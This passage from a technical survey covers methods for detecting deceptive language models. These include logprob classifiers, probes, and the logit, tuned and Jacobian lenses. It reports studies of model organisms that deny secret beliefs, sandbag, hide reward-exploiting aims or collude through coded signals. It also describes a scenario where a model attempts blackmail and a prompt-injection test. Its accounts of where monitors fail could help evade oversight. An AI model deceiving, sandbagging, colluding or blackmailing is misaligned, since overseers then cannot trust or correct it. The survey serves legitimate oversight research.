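For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. The lying prompts used pressure, role-play and direct instructions, and half told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general index of model ability. The logprob classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. The researchers could not train this classifier for models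 that always reason before they reply, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because the method needs an immediate "yes" or "no".

For the trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to test detection methods. They built seven types on both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, but left out one combination because it did not lie consistently. One type secretly believed the user was male, and another that the user was female. The other five invented academic citations, promoted themselves over rival models, steered users away from harming animals, gave undeserved praise to anyone who seemed to work at Anthropic, or did badly on purpose at mathematics questions in English.

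To make each model, Cooney and colleagues first wrote a prompt that described the secret behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, had another model tidy them up, and then trained the original model on the responses without the prompt. They kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the secret belief. For example, one model believed that the user was a woman, so it used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence into French. When the user asked about this directly, the model acknowledged the belief in its reasoning and then denied it in its answer.

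They also checked whether the beliefs affected behaviour on new kinds of question. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence of belief than earlier model organisms offered. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these earlier models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

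The detectors did much worse on the trained models. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The size of the logprob classifier's fall is a little uncertain, since the paper's separate results for the two original Qwen models on prompted lies are 0.76 and 0.80, both below the 0.85 in the table. Some of the fall comes from the threshold, which didn't suit the new lies, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell sharply.

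The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had confirmed the secret beliefs by looking for them in the written reasoning, which the judge also reads. A model that lied without mentioning it in its reasoning would have failed that check, and the judge would probably have missed the lie. Any test of this kind is partly circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test leaves out lies that nobody can yet verify.

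Training was not the main reason the logprob classifier failed. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its prompt, with no training, the classifier's balanced accuracy was still only 0.51 and its AUROC between 0.65 and 0.70. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted secret, so its decline does seem to come from training. The classifier probably failed because it detects a general readiness to lie, and a model that hides one fact but is otherwise honest need not answer unrelated questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that their method might fail on more capable models that lied only when it served a purpose.

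Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may help as one tool among several in an audit. Even a detector that does well on prompted lies would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. The best detector other than the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest open models. If it misclassified 9% of lies and 9% of honest answers, and 10 answers in 1,000 were lies, it would catch about nine of the lies and wrongly flag about 89 honest answers.

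The trained models also differ from a model that learned to lie by itself. They learned by copying responses to a written instruction, so they may still resemble prompted models. Nobody trained them to evade the detectors, and such training could make detection harder.

### When the false answer is the likelier one

A detector can also pass its tests by measuring something that is only correlated with the truth. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so true answers usually have a higher probability than false ones. A detector trained on ordinary examples may learn to recognise probable text instead of honest text, and its results will look good until it is tested on cases where the honest answer is not the probable one.

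Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.05. A monitor that flags answers with high surprisal would pass "Paris" (0.05 nats) and flag "Lyon" (3.00 nats). Now suppose the prompt begins with several wrong answers and explains that wrong answers earn points. The model might then give "Lyon" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and the same monitor would flag the correct answer (2.30 nats) and pass the wrong one (0.11 nats). If every pair of correct and wrong answers switched places like this, the monitor's AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

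von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a set of questions of this type, with example questions answered wrongly under a scoring rule that rewards false answers. They used it to test probes that read a model's hidden state, not detectors that read logprobs. The results matter for logprobs all the same, since a score computed from an answer's probability depends on likelihood by construction, whereas a probe might avoid it.

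Von Klinski and colleagues also tested the probes on role-play. Three models answered questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astrologer. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it. This is broader than Cooney and colleagues' definition, under which a model that fully adopts a character's beliefs might not be lying. At first, each honest answer followed an ordinary prompt and each false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a harder version, both answers followed the same character's prompt, which made the true answer the less likely of the two.

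The table gives the AUROC for five earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 |
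| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus prompts that demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the top row uses the same approach as the Apollo probe in Cooney and colleagues' tests. The Apollo probe did well when the prompts differed but slightly worse than chance when the relationship between truth and likelihood was reversed, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise likely text. The reversal did not affect some other probes, so a probe can learn to separate truth from likelihood.

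Besides likelihood, instruction-following can confound a probe. The Did-You-Lie probe scored perfectly when likelihood was reversed but failed when both role-play answers followed the same prompt, perhaps because it relies on whether an answer follows instructions. Another test compared correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.141, so it mostly rated the wrong but obedient answers as more honest. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5.

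The new probe in the last row was also trained on examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. In those examples, the wrong answer had over 99% of the model's total probability for the two options, so likelihood could not help the probe identify the true answer. Its perfect scores on the artificial tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training to remove these particular confounders. The improvement on role-play is better evidence that the method works. The researchers expect that other confounders remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the other models, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all the artificial tests but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

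The unrelated-questions detector is less vulnerable to this problem than a score based on the answer's own probability, because it never measures how likely the suspected lie was. An experiment by Pacchiardi and colleagues supports this. They inserted wrong answers, which were presumably unlikely for a truthful model, and the detector did not flag them.

### Reported belief and commitment

An overseer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this reported belief from commitment, which people often confuse with it. Commitment is how firmly the model says it could defend the answer if challenged. A dishonest salesperson, for example, could have low belief and high commitment. For each answer, the model chose one of ten levels on each scale, which Asad and colleagues converted to numbers from 0.05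 to 0.95.

The gap between belief and commitment was large when a prompt asked for false answers. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B's deceptive answers had an average belief of 0.07 and a commitment of 0.44 when the prompt told it to seem honest. When the prompt also asked for maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85, while belief was 0.05. Commitment, or qualities that accompany it, matters to readers. In 37 of the 47 cases where volunteers expressed a preference between two deceptive answers with different commitment scores, they said the answer with higher commitment was more likely to influence them.

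Training can also raise commitment. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 unethical choices, with no mention of deception or confidence. On a different set of scenarios, the share of its deceptive answers that showed high commitment rose from 5% to 40%, while the average reported belief over all its answers hardly changed.

To test detection, Asad and colleagues used prompts that did not ask for anything false. The questions came from two public benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, which put a model under pressure or give it conflicting goals. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, judged from the reasoning and the answer whether each response was deceptive. They then compared the two reports with the average probability of the tokens in the response. The table gives the AUROC when a low value of each measure counts as a sign of deception.

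| Model and benchmark | Reported belief | Commitment | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.608 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.522 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.737 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.754 |

For Qwen and GLM, asking the models about their beliefs always worked better than reading the token probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 compared with 0.52 to 0.74. Asking also needs no access to logprobs. P(True), which does need them, came close to reported belief for Qwen on MASK but was weaker in the other three comparisons.

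Token probability did better than reported belief only for GPT-OSS-20B. That model rarely deceived without being told to, so the token figure is based on only 33 deceptive responses and the belief figure on 27. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 0.68 to 0.82 for token probability and 0.50 to 0.70 for reported belief.

Whether deceptive responses have higher or lower token probabilities also depends on the model. When Asad and colleagues included the prompts that asked for falsehoods, using low token probability to flag deception on DeceptionBench gave an AUROC of 0.856 for GPT-OSS but 0.401 for GLM. A value below 0.5 means that the deceptive responses tended to have higher token probabilities than the others. For GLM, the direction also differed between benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.682 on the ethical dilemmas. These results partly reflect differences between the prompts,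 but they show that an overseer could not apply a rule such as "low probability suggests deception" from one model to another.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages token probabilities. Asad and colleagues averaged them over the whole response, including the reasoning and the model's reports about itself, which can hide a few revealing tokens. The labels probably also favored reported belief, because the judge looked for evidence in the reasoning that the model was deliberately misleading someone, and a model that has just written that its answer is false is likely to rate that answer low. The judge agreed with three other language models on only 70% to 82% of responses.

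The low ratings persisted when Asad and colleagues showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation without the earlier instructions, so the original prompt was not the only cause. The models gave answers that the judge had called deceptive an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest. An honest but unsure model would also give low ratings, so a low rating alone can't distinguish a lie from a guess.

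### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A model that did this on a test of dangerous skills could seem safer than it is. A model may also answer wrongly because it lacks the skill, so an evaluator who sees a wrong answer has to work out whether the model knew the right one.

Studies from April 2026 looked for sandbagging in the positions of the options a model chooses in a multiple-choice test. They use the word "entropy" for something other than the entropy of a next-token distribution. If $f_j$ is the share of questions on which the model chose option $j$, the entropy of its choices is

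$$H_{\text{choices}} = -\sum_j f_j \ln f_j$$

A model that spreads its choices evenly over four options has an entropy of 1.39 nats. One that chooses C for 85% of the questions and each other option for 5% has an entropy of 0.59. This entropy describes the model's choices over a whole test and doesn't measure how sure it was of any single answer. A model that was certain of every answer would have a token entropy near zero on each question, but its choices would still have an entropy of 1.39 nats if the correct options were evenly spread. Anyone with the text of the answers can compute this measure. A weak model that favours one letter when it doesn't know the answer could also have a low value, and a sandbagger that picked plausible wrong answers in varied positions would not produce a low value.

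Asad and colleagues provide evidence from token probabilities, although they present it as a test of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular signal sets off. They used models from Liars' Bench, a public collection for testing lie detectors. The models' makers had trained them to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained a trigger (a woman's name, an informal greeting or a time in the morning). Asad and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and trigger, and analysed the six where the training had worked and the model reported its confidence properly.

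| Model and trigger | Token probability, correct answers without trigger | Token probability, false answers with trigger | Reported belief in the false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, name | 0.910 | 0.823 | 0.844 |
| Gemma-3-27B, time | 0.908 | 0.781 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, greeting | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.548 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, time | 0.858 | 0.789 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, name | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
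| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 0.864 | 0.833 | 0.448 |

In five of the six cases, the false answers had lower token probabilities than the correct ones. Token probability detected the false answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98, often better than reported belief (0.62 to 0.85). This is the opposite of the result for Qwen and GLM under pressure, possibly because the training made the models give false answers without completely suppressing the true ones.

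The Qwen model with the name trigger showed no such sign. It answered 94% of the triggered questions wrongly, with token probabilities and reported beliefs similar to those for its correct answers. Token probability, belief and commitment all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. The model acts as though it believes the false answers, so it may not be lying by Cooney and colleagues' definition. An evaluator would still want to detect the underperformance, because the model's test score would be far below its ability.

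The same question about belief arises for the models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a password to control the behaviour. According to Cooney and colleagues, the developers thought these models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, so a detector that looks for signs of lying might find nothing. A good imitation of a weak model might also reproduce its uncertainty, and the probabilities would then look like those of a model that honestly doesn't know the answer.

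Cooney and colleagues asked five of these models and several ordinary ones 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. All five said "yes" when asked whether their training had taught them to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. But the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B also said "yes", although nobody had trained them to underperform. Across all 11 questions, Llama 3.3 70B made three false confessions and Llama 3.1 8B made six, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made none. A confession from a Llama model trained to sandbag is therefore weak evidence unless the original model, without that training, answers "no" to the same question. Logprobs might show that the training made "yes" more likely even where both models say it, but the published results give only the replies.

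## Reading predictions from a model's middle layers

A language model computes its next-token distribution through a series of layers. An overseer who can read the model's internal state after any layer can convert it into a provisional distribution, as if the model had stopped there. This could help catch lies that the model tells with high probability, because the middle layers might still hold the true answer when the final distribution gives it almost no weight.

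### The logit lens

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each token's position, every layer reads the hidden state, takes in information from earlier tokens, and adds its result to the state. If $h_\ell$ is the state before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the network normalises the state, which puts its numbers on a standard scale, and multiplies it by the output matrix $W$ to get the logits. The logit lens does the same to an earlier state and leaves out the remaining layers:

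$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W \,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and found that the provisional distributions in GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final one, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The method needs no training because it reuses the model's own output matrix.

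The table shows what a reading might look like for model B in the bridge example, if the model had 32 layers. The numbers are invented.

| After layer | Most likely token | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "bridge" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | "very" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 | "unsafe" | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 28 | "safe" | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 32 (the real output) | "safe" | 0.98 | 0.01 |

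"Unsafe" is the top prediction at layer 20, but the output shows no sign of doubt. The model may have suppressed a warning, or the later layers may have corrected a crude early guess, which is part of their normal function. Later layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one without any deceit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens to trace where models suppress the correct answer when they count characters, a task on which a wrong answer is an ordinary mistake.

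### The tuned lens

The logit lens works badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. At most of that model's layers, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

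There are two reasons for this. The layers that the lens leaves out may add something to the state that does not average to zero, so the lens reads an incomplete sum. Layers also encode the same information in different ways, while the output matrix suits only the encoding at the end. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W \,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

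Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until $q_\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$ on ordinary text. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

$$D(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_{\ell,i}}$$

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better on every model family tested. When Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the hidden state at one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Vicuna is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. An auditor may not need a new lens for every fine-tuned version of a model.

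The lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is a drawback for oversight. If a model regularly dropped a certain kind of answer in its last layers, the lens could learn to drop it too.

Answers read from a network's middle layers with the tuned lens can be more accurate than its final output. Belrose and colleagues gave three small models a sentence-comparison task, preceded by examples with wrong answers. Accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance at the output. The wrong examples seem to have taken effect mainly in the later layers.

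This suggested that misleading input might leave a recognisable trace across the layers. To test this, Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. Such an instruction, hidden in text that a model reads, is called a prompt injection. A detector trained only on normal prompts recorded the logprob of every possible answer at every layer and flagged unusual patterns.

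The AUROC was 1.00 on five tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four, using whichever of two standard outlier-detection methods did better on each task. The logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how far one middle layer's hidden state was from its usual range, also scored 1.00 on those five tasks. It did much better on a sixth (1.00 against 0.74) and clearly worse on only one (0.57 against 0.81). The provisional predictions therefore added little beyond what could be detected from the hidden state directly. All the injected prompts contained nearly the same extra sentence, and the test included no harmless sentences that were similarly unusual, so the false-alarm rate on varied real text is unknown.

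### Words that a model is ready to say

A third lens drops the aim of forecasting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change in a middle-layer state would affect the final state, both at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$, and averages the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

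$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, so a high rank does not mean that the word is about to appear. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, uses the example of basketball to explain how this lens differs from the tuned lens. The tuned lens predicts where the model's processing will end up, so it also picks up ideas that usually follow from basketball. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a change too small to set off further processing, so it stays closer to what the state contains at that point. Most of its measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens.

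Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for training chatbots, and to conceal this aim. They read the lens at the start of the model's replies to ordinary requests, such as multiplying 17 by 23. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden aim. Neither word appeared when they used the logit lens on the model with the hidden aim.

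This is good evidence that training left a trace in the middle layers. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have discovered the aim, because the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the other words on the list were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat".

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) shows how often suspicious words turn up in the readings of honest agents. The study ran groups of four agents, all copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and secretly instructed two agents in some groups to work against the assigned task. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readings, as did 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. At these rates, if 10 agents in 1,000 were colluding, a monitor that flagged these words would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag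 about 327 honest agents. Words for remorse appeared in 51 colluding agents and only three honest ones, so a monitor that relied on them alone would raise fewer false alarms but miss about half the colluders.

The reviewer, who reproduced the lens paper's core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, expects many false positives as well as misses. The reviewer thinks the lens will mainly help auditors come up with hypotheses to check in other ways.

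### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the logit lens with simple questioning. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. The models learned to give hints without ever saying the word or confirming a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

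The researchers read the lens at layer 32, where the secret word often had a high probability. They averaged each token's probability over the whole reply, removed the tokens that the model had written, and took the highest-ranked remaining tokens as guesses. For "smile", the probability peaked between layers 30 and 37, often at unremarkable tokens such as "a" and "the".

| Method | Word found in at least one of ten tries | Success per try |
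|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Writing the start of its reply ("My secret word is") | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per try | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per try | 75% | 35% |

The lens clearly revealed something that direct questions did not, but with one guess per try it did much worse than the two best text-only methods. Its 75% came from up to 50 guesses per model, compared with ten for the text methods. The game also favoured guessing from the hints, which are meant to let a player work out the word. A model with a hidden aim would not normally offer hints about it.

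The follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used less obvious secrets. One model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed encoded instructions and refused to reveal them. Others responded as if the user were a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The remaining three were hidden-word models. A smaller language model served as the auditor and guessed the secret, with or without the output of each method.

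On ordinary requests, tokens from the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, while tokens from the original model, which had not learned the secret, generally did not help. This comparison matters because a lens always produces some words, and an auditor can read meaning into them.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, text methods were again better. One was to write the start of the model's reply, as before, and another was to have the model write the user's next message, beginning with "Yes, it's:". These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The lens did better than the plain replies but worse than these methods. Every method mostly failed on the hidden words. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the state that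 the lens reads. An auditor should therefore apply the lens while the model is doing a task that depends on the suspected knowledge, such as giving advice that differs by gender, rather than while it is denying an accusation.

Narrow training can also make a lens look better than it is. In an earlier draft of this second study, the hidden-word and gender models were trained only on data related to their secrets. Their internal states were then always biased towards the secret, and methods that read those states were unrealistically effective on the hidden words. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed much of this advantage. The 20 models in the first study were trained without this extra data, so even the 35% in the table may be too high.

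The secrets in both studies came from brief fine-tuning. The models acted on these secrets, but this does not show whether they believed what they denied. Secrets learned over long training may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read.

### Changes of prediction between layers

An overseer may be able to use a lens without finding the secret itself. If a model computes a true answer and then overrides it, its top prediction might change more often from layer to layer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measured this by counting the different tokens that come top in the upper layers $U$:

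$$D = \big|\{\arg\max_i q_{\ell,i} : \ell \in U\}\big|$$

If the top tokens in five layers are "Paris", "Paris", "Lyon", "Lyon" and "Lyon", then $D$ is 2. The experiment used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, in three conditions:

- The honest condition used a model that had learned to answer simple factual questions correctly, unless a trigger word came first.
- The deceptive condition used the same model with the trigger word, which made it give a wrong answer.
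- The "naive liar" was a separate model that had learned only the wrong answers.

The third condition is a useful control because the two models that answer wrongly give the same answers, but only one has also learned the right ones. The count separated deceptive answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the naive liar's with 0.97, so the signal does not come only from the answers being wrong.

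It may not come from deception either. The deceptive condition is the only one with a trigger word, and the only one in which a model switches away from another answer it has learned. A model that switched from "Paris" to "the French capital" on a trigger might change its top token just as often, and the experiment had no such control. Nyoma tested on only 20 facts and reports the layer count only for this very small model.

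Difficulty can also change predictions late in the network. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing. On all 11 tasks they report, this layer tended to be later for questions the model had learned later in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. An honest model could therefore look unstable on a hard question. Nyoma found a related problem with residual rank, a measure that reflects how hard the hidden states are to compress. It was higher for lies than for honest answers in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but in the smallest of the modern chat models tested, honest mistakes raised it too.

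The logit lens also rarely showed what the deceptive model was hiding, recovering the true answer in only 5% to 15% of cases. Nyoma attributes this to GPT-2's middle layers not decoding cleanly through the output matrix, so the experiment does not show whether the true answer was missing from those layers or present but unreadable. Some of the changes in the top token could be noise from the same source.

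### What a lens can miss

Every lens here gives its results as single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a prompt injection can appear only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. An idea with no short name may be spread over many tokens and never rank highly. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the words relate, so "threat", "user" and "shutdown" could describe a threat to the user or a threat from the user.

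Readings from early layers are the least reliable. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used the logit lens only on the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. In the final layers, a lens mostly shows the coming output, which an overseer can see anyway. The useful range lies in between and differs between models, so an auditor has to find it before looking for anything unknown.

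A reading that shows no sign of a problem is also poor evidence that there isn't one. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do well-practised tasks without using the representations that their lens reads. The lens might likewise miss a harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough.

A word that appears in a middle-layer reading may have no effect on the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks first. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) likewise notes that a clear reading shows that the information is present in a form the output matrix can decode, but not that later layers use it.

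Researchers test whether a model's internal state affects its output by changing the state and watching the output. In Molinari and Bettineschi's card-counting game, one agent used harmless-looking remarks to signal to another whether the count was negative, neutral or "hot". When the researchers swapped the directions for "negative" and "hot" in the receiving agent's middle layers, it read 57% of the negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect. The receiver was evidently using the "negative" and "hot" directions to decode the signal.

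Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail an executive. Before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words that mark the scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which it said this was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs. The outside reviewer warns that such interventions are less precise than readings, because each direction only approximates the concept and removing it can disturb other things.

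Nyoma's attempt had the opposite result. A direction in the hidden state separated lies from honest answers very well, but adding it to an honest model produced no plausible lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lying model never restored the truth. Such a direction can still help an auditor choose which transcripts to inspect, but explaining why a model acted as it did also requires testing whether adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behavior.

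### Comparison with trained probes

A probe uses the same hidden states as a lens, but it is trained on labelled examples to make one judgement, such as whether a reply is deceptive. It can use information that doesn't correspond to any word. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise when a model was arguing for a wrong answer. Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the network. Boxo and colleagues doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request amounts to real deception.

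Molinari and Bettineschi compared probes and lens readings directly. Their method, J-PACT, uses the Jacobian lens without labels to look for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. A simpler method scores words related to collusion. The table gives the average AUROC over four models.

| Scenarios | Trained probe | Collusion-related words | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
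| Similar to the probe's training examples | 0.993 | 0.745 | 0.921 |
| Agents with different roles, each read once | 0.729 | 0.652 | 0.519 |
| Coded signals in the card game | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

The probe was best or nearly best throughout, so it is generally the better choice for an overseer with suitable labelled examples. It lost much of its accuracy when the agents had different roles, but J-PACT did worse, falling to about chance, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts. A lens has the advantage that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. A probe trained to detect collusion scores only collusion, whereas a lens can show a word such as "reward" that suggests a different problem.

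## Backdoors, tampered text and changed models

Anomaly detection compares a model's output with a record of how the model normally behaves. Like a lens, it can help an overseer who doesn't know what fault to look for. It has four steps:

1. The overseer records the model's probabilities on some prompts at a time when the model is presumably working properly.
2. The overseer chooses a statistic, which is a number that grows as new probabilities move away from the recorded ones.
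3. The overseer computes this statistic for more normal output and sets a threshold that only a small share of it, such as 1%, exceeds. That share is the false-alarm rate.
4. The overseer computes the statistic for new output and raises an alarm if it is above the threshold.

People searching for backdoors usually assume that a rare codeword or pattern triggers the bad behaviour. Anomaly detection makes no assumption about the cause, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out. The false-alarm rate has to be low enough for the number of tests, because at 1% an hourly check would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

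A common statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used to train the tuned lens. It sums $p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$ over all tokens in the vocabulary, where $p$ is the new distribution and $q$ is the recorded one.

Suppose model A in the bridge example gave "safe", "unsafe" and "other" probabilities of 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04 when the overseer recorded them, and now gives 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The three terms of the divergence are 0.086, −0.072 and 0, which sum to 0.014 nats. If someone had replaced model A with model B, the divergence would be 0.57 nats. Greedy decoding prints "safe" in every case, so neither change would show in the text.

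The divergence also measures how hard a change is to detect by sampling. At 0.014 nats per answer, it takes an average of about 220 sampled answers before the sample is 20 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. The change in probability from 0.52 to 0.60 can be seen in the logprobs from a single request, unless the measurements fluctuate by that much.

### Tracking a model behind an interface

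People who use a model over the internet can't see whether the provider has altered it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested a very cheap check. They send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token of output with its top-k logprobs. They do this ten times on each of two occasions, average the logprob of each token, and compute

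$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \rvert$$

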